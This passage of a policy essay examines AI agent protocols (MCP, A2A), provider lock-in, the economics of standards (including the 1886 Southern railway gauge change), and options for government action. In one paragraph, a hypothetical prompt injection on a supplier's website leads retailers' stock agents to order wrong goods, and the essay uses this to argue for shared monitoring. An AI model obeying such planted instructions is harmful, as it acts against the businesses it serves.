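A company can also cut off access to its model or try to keep an agent off its site. Anthropic temporarily cut off the coding application Windsurf's direct access to Claude when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent shopped on Amazon for its users, alleging that the agent had identified itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity replied that Comet was acting with its users' authority. Chaffer suggests in *On the Institutional Origins of the Agentic Web* that the user should decide whom an agent represents, while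 the platform decides where it may go. Agents would carry credentials that work on any site, so no single registry could exclude them everywhere.

### When the provider runs the whole agent

Developers used to run an agent's loop on their own machines, so they could change models without changing much else. OpenAI's Responses interface moved this loop to OpenAI's servers. Google later launched a similar service, the Interactions API, and Anthropic can also run tool calls and manage context on its servers.

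Hosting the loop saves time because the developer doesn't have to resend the whole context after every tool call. But the Social Science Research Council argues that it also favours the provider's own tools. OpenAI's web search can run close to the agent, while a call to another company's MCP server has to leave OpenAI's network and return. If that trip adds 150 milliseconds and a task needs 40 calls in sequence, the user waits six seconds longer. The council gives no measurements of the actual difference.

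Suppose a developer has used OpenAI's Responses interface to build a customer service agent for a shop, and wants to move it to Google's. The agent looks up orders through the shop's own MCP server, and it uses OpenAI's tools to search product manuals and the web. OpenAI also stores the conversations.

| Part of the agent | What the move involves |
|---|---|
| MCP server for orders | Works as before, once the developer connects it and sets up its login |
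| Instructions to the model | The text moves, but the developer has to test it with the new model |
| Product manuals | The files move, but the developer has to build a new search index |
| Web search | The developer replaces it with Google's tool or an independent MCP server |
| Code that runs the agent | The developer rewrites it or uses an adapter |
| Stored conversations | They move only if the developer has a copy or can export them |

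MCP makes only the first row easy. The developer could have prepared for the move by keeping copies of the conversations and using independent MCP servers for both kinds of search, though this would have taken more work and might have made answers slower.

Providers could remove the speed advantage by letting other companies' MCP servers run beside the hosted agent. The Social Science Research Council notes that nothing in MCP prevents this and that the main providers already run developers' code in a similar way. But in December 2025, their hosted agents supported only remote MCP servers.

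### Merit or dependence?

Jim Zemlin, who heads the Linux Foundation, thinks it may be harmless for one company's implementation to become the default. Zemlin gave TechCrunch the example of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, which beat its competitors. In Zemlin's view, the history of open source shows that "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control". Zemlin has an interest in defending the foundation's model, but the argument is reasonable. Many developers may choose a hosted agent or another tool simply because it works better.

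Kubernetes is an imperfect comparison, because anyone can run its code, while only OpenAI can run OpenAI's hosted agent. Recent cooperation between competitors supports Zemlin more directly. After MCP Apps, OpenAI contributed Open Responses to the foundation in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026) describes it as a common format, based on the Responses interface, for exchanging requests, replies and tool calls with different model providers. If other providers adopt it, the shop's developer will have less code to rewrite when switching providers, but the old provider will still hold the stored conversations and the search index.

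The Social Science Research Council accepts that companies have a good record of sharing such features but warns that they may stop. O'Reilly writes in *Missing Mechanisms for the Agentic Economy* (Asimov's Addendum) that MCP turned a race for a single dominant platform into a market that could have many winners. But he also asks who decides whether ChatGPT shows a traveller Booking.com or Airbnb, and doubts OpenAI's assurance that commercial considerations play no part. His own company wants to sell skills to agents and would benefit from neutral selection.

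An experiment could test whether a hosted agent favours its provider's tools. Researchers would offer the agent two search tools, the provider's own and an independent one, that return identical results at the same speed, and swap their descriptions halfway through 1,000 requests. If the agent's choices change with the descriptions, the independent company can compete by writing a better one. If the agent keeps choosing the provider's tool after the swap, the provider is favouring its own product. A second test would move the independent server next to the agent. A large rise in its use would suggest that control over hosting, rather than the quality of the tool, had held it back.

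It is harder to tell whether stored context keeps developers with a provider, because those who expect to switch may avoid storing anything there. A sudden change in the provider's policy would help show whether it does. Suppose 5 percent of a provider's customers leave each month after a competitor releases a better model. The provider then lets customers export their conversations and memories, and the monthly rate rises to 15 percent among customers with a lot of stored data but stays at 5 percent among those with little. Stored data was probably keeping customers from leaving. If the rate instead stays at 5 percent in both groups, most of the customers who remain probably prefer the product or face some other obstacle to leaving.

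## When does the chance to change a standard close, and what can policy do first?

A government that wants to reduce dependence on a few companies can act while an agent protocol is young or wait until its effects are clearer. In *Some new standards for the economics of standardization in the information age* (1987), Paul David, who made QWERTY famous among economists, argued that policy can easily change which standard wins only during a narrow window, before one has a large lead. Officials have the most influence then but know the least about the technology, so David compared them to blind giants. He called the users of the losing standard angry orphans.

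Suppose 300 clinics build appointment agents on one protocol, and the industry then settles on another. The clinics' software still runs, but suppliers stop fixing it and new partners don't support it. The clinics may ask the government to keep the old protocol in use or to pay for replacements, so the dispute over protocols can continue after the industry has settled on one.

Early users have a large influence over a standard. One defence of this is that they also risk becoming orphans, users left with a technology that has lost support. Greenstein replied that this doesn't answer the main policy question of whether society ends up with a suitable technology.

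David suggested that governments try to delay the market's commitment and use the time to give buyers better information. A drawback of delay is that it splits the people who adopt in the meantime among smaller networks.

### Back the leader, back the laggard or wait

Cabral and Kretschmer modeled this dilemma by building on Arthur's model, in which developers arrive one at a time and a large enough lead locks in one of two standards. In their version, the better standard is the one most developers prefer. The government knows that one is better but not which. It can steer some developers to either standard through subsidies or its own purchases.

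The best policy depends on how much the government cares about future users. In the earlier example, protocol A had 8 users and B had 4, and a developer who preferred B got 8.5 from B and 8 from A. Each existing user also gains 1 from every newcomer to the same protocol. If the government steers this developer to A, the developer loses 0.5, but existing users gain 8 instead of 4, so the net gain is 3.5. A government that cares only about the present should therefore support the leading protocol.

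A government that cares mainly about the future should support the protocol that is behind. Cabral and Kretschmer show that this support should cancel half of the other protocol's lead. The table applies their formulas to a market in which 60 percent of developers prefer the better protocol and a lead of 5 causes lock-in.

| Policy | Chance that the better protocol wins |
|---|---|
| Push the leader into lock-in when it is 4 ahead | 84% |
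| Do nothing | 88% |
| Steer one developer to the laggard when it is 2 behind | 89% |
| Steer two developers to the laggard when it is 4 behind | 92% |

A lead is evidence that the leader is better, so the government shouldn't cancel all of it. Cancelling half gives more developers time to reveal what they prefer, and if the leader is better, it will probably still win. Acting at a lead of 4 works better than acting at 2 because the government has seen more choices by then. A very patient government should therefore wait until just before lock-in. For governments between the two extremes, doing nothing may be the best policy.

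The advice to wait is hard to follow, because a real government can't tell where lock-in begins. If it waits until the lead is 20, cancelling half of that lead leaves 10, and every newcomer will still choose the leader. The model also leaves out adapters and new versions, both of which make waiting safer.

A government should also be more patient about technologies that are likely to last longer. Cabral and Kretschmer contrast colour television, which was likely to serve many future viewers, with digital audio tape, which had a short expected life. By the same reasoning, a government should be more patient about an agent identification method that hospitals may use for 20 years than about a message format for office assistants.

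Public agencies can also decide which technology wins without intending to. In one of Cabral and Kretschmer's examples, the US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines when about a dozen reactor designs were competing. By the time a civilian market emerged, the light-water design was too far ahead for the others to catch up, although the economist Robin Cowan wrote that experts considered it inferior. In another of their examples, the US Department of Agriculture supported one method of pest control for a limited time and farmers stayed with it permanently, which economists judged to be the best available outcome. A defence ministry that wrote one agent protocol into all its contracts could have as much influence, with good or bad results.

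### 13,000 miles of track in 36 hours

American railways changed a standard about half a century after the first lines opened. Early railways chose their gauge, the distance between the rails, to suit local needs and engineering traditions. Puffert (2000), in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830–1890*, counts nine regions by the 1860s, each with its own common gauge. By the early 1880s, most track in the South was 5 feet wide, while nearly all other American track was 4 feet 8.5 inches.

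Railways with different gauges used steam hoists as an adapter. At each border, a hoist lifted a car so that workers could replace its wheels and chassis with a set of the other gauge. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) explains why this was a poor substitute for a common gauge. Trains had to wait for a free hoist, and railways had to keep yards full of spare wheels. The converted cars also damaged the track, ran slowly and could tip over on curves.

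Even so, few Southern railways had reason to convert alone. A railway at the border would only have moved the break in gauge from one end of its track to the other, and one further south would have cut itself off from its neighbours.

In July 1885 a group of Southern railways decided to convert their track gauge together, and in February 1886 they committed to a date. On the evening of 30 May they stopped their trains. Over the next 36 hours, workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. The new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches was close enough to the national standard for trains to run through. The share of Southern track compatible with the rest of the country rose from 29 percent in 1885 to 92 percent in 1887.

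Gross estimates the total cost at at least $1.2 million, about $31 million in 2019 money. One of the smaller railways spent about 1.6 times what breaks in gauge had directly cost it the year before, so it could recover the money in less than two years.

The railways could coordinate so well because they belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which fixed freight prices and punished members that charged less. The cartel gave them a place to plan the conversion and let them keep the profits. On the shorter routes in Gross's sample, the share of freight that travelled entirely by rail rose from 40 to 56 percent, mostly because freight moved from steamships to rail. But the cartel didn't lower its prices, and total freight grew no faster on these routes than on longer ones, where the change mattered less.

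Gross thinks the conversion might not have happened at that time or on that scale without the cartel or a merger. This is a judgement about one case, but it shows why regulators should watch companies that coordinate a technical change. The companies can use the same meeting to set a useful date for the change and to keep the benefits from customers by fixing prices. Congress outlawed such price-fixing in 1890, and the Agentic AI Foundation gives its members a lawful place to agree, but only on technical matters.

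### Four signs that a window is closing

The railway conversion suggests that a standard's age is a poor guide to whether people can still change it. The earlier example of a user with 100 partners gives a better guide. Let g be what the user gains from a new protocol regardless of who else uses it, and c the cost of switching. The user has n partners, of whom m have moved or will move at the same time, and an adapter preserves a share k of the value of partners on the other protocol. The user gains by moving if

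g − c > (n − 2m)(1 − k).

Each partner who moves counts twice, because the old network loses a partner and the new one gains one. In the example, where g is 30, c is 5 and n is 100, the user follows once 38 partners have moved. An adapter that preserves half of the value lowers that number to 26.

Four signs of a closing window follow from this inequality and from the historical cases, and an outsider can check each of them:

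1. **Nobody can update the deployed systems.** Workers could move a rail, but nobody may be able to change the software in an abandoned server or a sealed medical device. The share of systems that received any update in the past year is a useful measure.
2. **The benefits require many independent parties to move together.** The number of organisations that must agree before the first one gains is more informative than the total number of users.
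3. **No adapter keeps old partners reachable.** Testers can run the same tasks with and without the adapter and compare the success rates.
4. **Outside rules or hardware assume the old design.** South Korea's certificate rules kept customers dependent on ActiveX long after its original purpose had gone. Regulators can count the laws, contracts and certified devices that name a particular protocol.

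One sign is rarely enough to show that the window has closed. The Southern railways had to switch together, but a cartel could organise them. The move to IPv6 has taken decades, partly because the old and new addresses weren't directly compatible and no one could set a switching date for the whole internet. The window has effectively closed when the second and third signs are both present and nobody can coordinate the users. It has also closed for most users if the first or fourth sign applies to most of the installed base.

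### How far the window is open for agents

The table applies the four signs to five parts of the agent stack. The judgements draw on the evidence from earlier sections and on public initiatives in 2026.

| Part | State in late 2026 | Signs of closing | Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool connection | MCP leads, and its July revision can run beside older versions | Many servers may have no active owner, but adapters work | Open for new versions, narrower for a rival | High for new versions, moderate for a rival |
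| Agent-to-agent messages | A2A reached a stable version in March, but its use is largely unmeasured | Some devices assume it, notably Huawei's | Open | Low to moderate |
| Identity and permissions | Standards bodies are still working on basic designs | Few so far, but bank and government rules could add them quickly | Open | Moderate that it is open, low on how long |
| Payments | OpenAI and Google support different protocols | Shops, agents and payment companies have to agree | Open | Low |
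| Registries | The official MCP registry had 49,562 records in October | Software depends on registered names, though others can copy the records | Open for new directories, narrower for names | Moderate |

Confidence that the standard can still change is highest for new versions of MCP, because its maintainers have already changed the core of the protocol. The evidence that a rival could replace MCP is indirect. AI can write adapters for many tools, but no well-funded rival has tried yet.

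The chance to change a standard may close soonest for identity, because many organisations will build on whichever method they adopt first. Suppose a traveller lets an agent spend up to $500 on a hotel. The hotel has to know whom the agent represents, the bank has to know the limit, and both have to learn immediately if the traveller withdraws permission. If 20 banks write different methods into their contracts and security rules, switching to a common method later will require 20 sets of lawyers and auditors as well as new code.

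Payment protocols may stay divided for longer. Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report on a panel held in India that February, describes OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol. A shop could support both, which would cost more than supporting one but leave time to learn which works better. The chance to choose between them could end suddenly if a large card network or marketplace accepted only one.

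### What public bodies have done so far

The United States has concentrated on voluntary standards. On 17 February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which once wrote OSI into federal purchasing rules. NIST's launch announcement, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, promises agents that people can adopt with confidence and that work together securely and smoothly.

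According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme has three parts. The centre will help industry develop standards and promote American leadership in international standards bodies, encourage community-maintained open-source protocols, and support research on agent security and identity.

NIST spent the first months collecting views. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), comments on agent security were due on 9 March and comments on a paper about identity on 2 April. The centre also planned meetings with schools, hospitals and financial companies about what kept them from using AI.

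By autumn, NIST was still explaining the basics of agent identity. Fisher (2026) argued in August, in *Back to the Future*, that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) set out principles for designing one in October, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The government has its own reason to hurry, since US intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that federal agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

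On the panel in India, the head of the centre defended the voluntary approach with the example of car brake lights. Digital Watch reports that they are red because manufacturers agreed on the colour with NIST's help, not because the government ordered it. But US federal safety rules now require red brake lights, so the example fits a sequence in which industry agrees first and regulators later make the result compulsory. Pillsbury expects something similar in finance, where voluntary agent standards may come to influence purchasing requirements and supervision. Pillsbury is a law firm and gains clients from such warnings, but banks do often treat official guidance as a minimum.

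Two international bodies, the IETF and the W3C, maintain many of the standards that agents already depend on. In 2025, the IETF set up a group on methods for websites to verify which bot or agent is sending a request. In a W3C community group, engineers from Google and Microsoft have worked on WebMCP, a way for a web page to offer tools to an agent in the browser. Community group reports are not official W3C standards.

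*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) reports less direct duplication between the two organisations than one might expect, which makes a damaging contest between them less likely. But it also lists ISO, IEEE, OASIS, the OpenID Foundation, the Linux Foundation and the International Telecommunication Union as active in AI standards. A small company can't send an engineer to all eight, so large companies may have more influence even where every meeting is open.

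The European Union has passed broader laws that affect agents but do not choose an agent protocol. Its AI Act sets duties according to risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give users their data in a usable form and requires the largest messaging services to connect with competitors that ask. A third law requires every member state to offer people and organisations a digital identity wallet by about the end of 2026. An agent could use such a wallet to show whom it represents if there were a suitable method of delegation.

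China has put more emphasis on rapid use. In August 2025 its State Council set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of agents and a new generation of smart devices by 2027. A fast rollout could create a large installed base before anyone finishes the standards for identity and permissions. Chinese developers also take part in international work. Those behind the Agent Network Protocol, which lets agents prove their identity without a central registry, helped start a W3C community group on agent protocols in 2025.

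None of these initiatives has yet forced the market to choose an agent protocol, so changing course is still possible. But companies are still building on MCP while the official work continues.

### Seven policy options

Governments have at least seven ways to respond, and each addresses a different obstacle to change.

| Option | What it can achieve | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Convening companies | Agreement on a common design or date | Large companies choose what suits them, or coordinate prices |
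| Purchasing rules | Early demand for a standard | Agencies buy products they don't use, or a large order decides the market |
| Mandates | A move by everyone at once | The law preserves a poor early design |
| Interoperability duties | Access to a dominant company's users or services | The company complies slowly, or opens a security gap |
| Conformance tests | Evidence that products follow the specification | Companies build for the test and neglect other faults |
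| Planned deprecation | A known end date for an old design | Systems without active owners stop working |
| Waiting | Better information before a commitment | The lead becomes too large to reverse |

Convening companies makes most sense when they would all gain from switching standards together but none wants to go first. It costs little, and a company that disagrees can still refuse. It does little about abandoned servers, because their owners won't take part.

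A purchasing rule is safer if it describes what the buyer needs instead of naming a protocol. An agency could require that it be able to export all its records and move its agents to another supplier within 30 days. It should then test this by moving a few agents each year, because under the federal rule that favoured OSI, agencies could buy the required products without using them.

Mandates can do the most good and the most harm. Europe's GSM rule sped up adoption, but the same rule worldwide would have shut out CDMA. If a mandate is necessary, an expiry date makes a mistake easier to correct. For example, lawmakers could require one method of identifying agents for five years, then compare it with newer methods before deciding whether to renew the requirement.

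An interoperability duty is useful when a dominant company profits from keeping rivals out. Greenstein cites claims that IBM helped block a common character code for mainframe computers. But access can take time even after a law requires it. Europe's messaging duty applied from March 2024, and Meta did not start connecting WhatsApp to its first two outside services until 20 months later. A similar duty for AI assistants could require providers to export a user's stored memories in a common format if the user consents.

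Conformance tests carry less risk of favouring the wrong standard because they check products against a specification that companies can still revise. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic compared independent tests of AI systems to crash ratings for cars. In October, Scale published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A similar partnership could test whether agents stay within spending limits and stop when a user withdraws permission. Testers should change some of the tasks every year so that developers can't prepare for a fixed list.

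Planned deprecation suits software with active owners. MCP's normal minimum deprecation period of twelve months may be enough for a cloud service but far too short for a hospital robot that needs recertification. A government could reduce the number of users stranded with an unsupported version by setting a longer period for certified devices and paying for a shared adapter.

Waiting is reasonable as long as somebody keeps checking the four signs. Otherwise, a government may not learn that the chance to change a standard has passed until it tries to act.

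### How soon should governments act?

Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, thinks governments should mostly monitor for now. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan uses "agent infrastructure" to mean the shared systems and protocols that make agents useful and safe. Private companies have good reasons to build most of it, because people are more likely to buy an agent if they can limit its spending, undo its mistakes and use it with many websites.

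Chan examines whether private infrastructure will be secure, treat all agents fairly and work with competing systems. Companies may spend too little on security because users don't notice it, but private firms led the move to encrypted websites. A platform might favour its own agents or refuse to transfer a business's reputation to another platform. Chan sees no evidence of such problems yet and recommends that governments watch for them. Consumer agencies could test new agents, and statistical agencies could measure where companies use them.

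Chan thinks government is clearly necessary in only one case. If a business wants its agent to show an official ID to a supplier, the government has to provide a way to check that the ID is genuine. Providing that check should be cheap where digital IDs already exist, and it doesn't require officials to choose between MCP, A2A and a future competitor.

Chan also thinks the case for government involvement is stronger where the benefits go to society as a whole. Suppose several retailers use the same company's agent to manage their stock. An attacker hides an instruction on a supplier's website, and every agent that reads the page orders the wrong goods. Each retailer sees only its own strange order. A system that combined anonymous reports from all of them could detect the attack, but few customers would choose an agent because its maker contributed to such a system.

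Financial markets have shared monitoring and circuit breakers, which temporarily stop trading when prices fall too fast. As Chan notes, US regulators standardised circuit breakers after the 1987 stock market crash, and the council that monitors risks to the whole financial system was set up after the 2008 crisis. Governments can therefore act after a failure, but in both cases the losses had already happened, which supports acting earlier.

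The disagreement depends on costs and probabilities, as an invented example shows. Suppose that adding a standard emergency stop to 1,000 banking agents today costs $1,000 each, or $1 million in total, and that including it in later agents costs almost nothing. If banks wait five years, they will have 50,000 agents, and adding the stop will cost $5,000 each, or $250 million. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance that regulators will eventually require a stop and, if they do, a 40 percent chance that today's design would meet their needs. Acting now then avoids an expected cost of 0.05 × 0.4 × $250 million = $5 million, five times the $1 million spent.

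Waiting becomes cheaper if a poor early design is expensive to remove. With a 60 percent chance that today's design proves unsuitable and a removal cost of $10 million, the expected cost of acting early rises by $6 million, to $7 million. The calculation leaves out the damage an emergency could do before banks had a stop, which would favour early action, and the damage from a false alarm, which would favour waiting.

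This makes reversibility at least as important as timing. A regulator could ask banks to try an emergency stop as an optional extension to their agent protocol, with an expiry date and regular drills. The banks would learn whether it worked and could withdraw it without changing how their agents call tools. Identity rules could start the same way, requiring an agent to prove whom it represents and what it may do but allowing a choice of methods.

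The evidence on fair treatment and interoperability has also become less reassuring than it was in Chan's account. Slack's owner and other companies have restricted Glean's access to business data while selling products that compete with Glean's, and users have had trouble moving an assistant's memories elsewhere. These cases justify more than passive monitoring, though not a compulsory protocol. Regulators could ask companies to explain such restrictions and require data exports where the explanation is weak.

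Government action can also fail for reasons other than timing. Chan warns that officials may lack the technical skill to build infrastructure, that companies may lobby to weaken it and that people may avoid it for fear of surveillance. The last concern is most serious for an emergency stop, since anyone who controls it could also shut down lawful agents. A law that creates an emergency stop should limit who can use it and for how long, and require a public record of every use.
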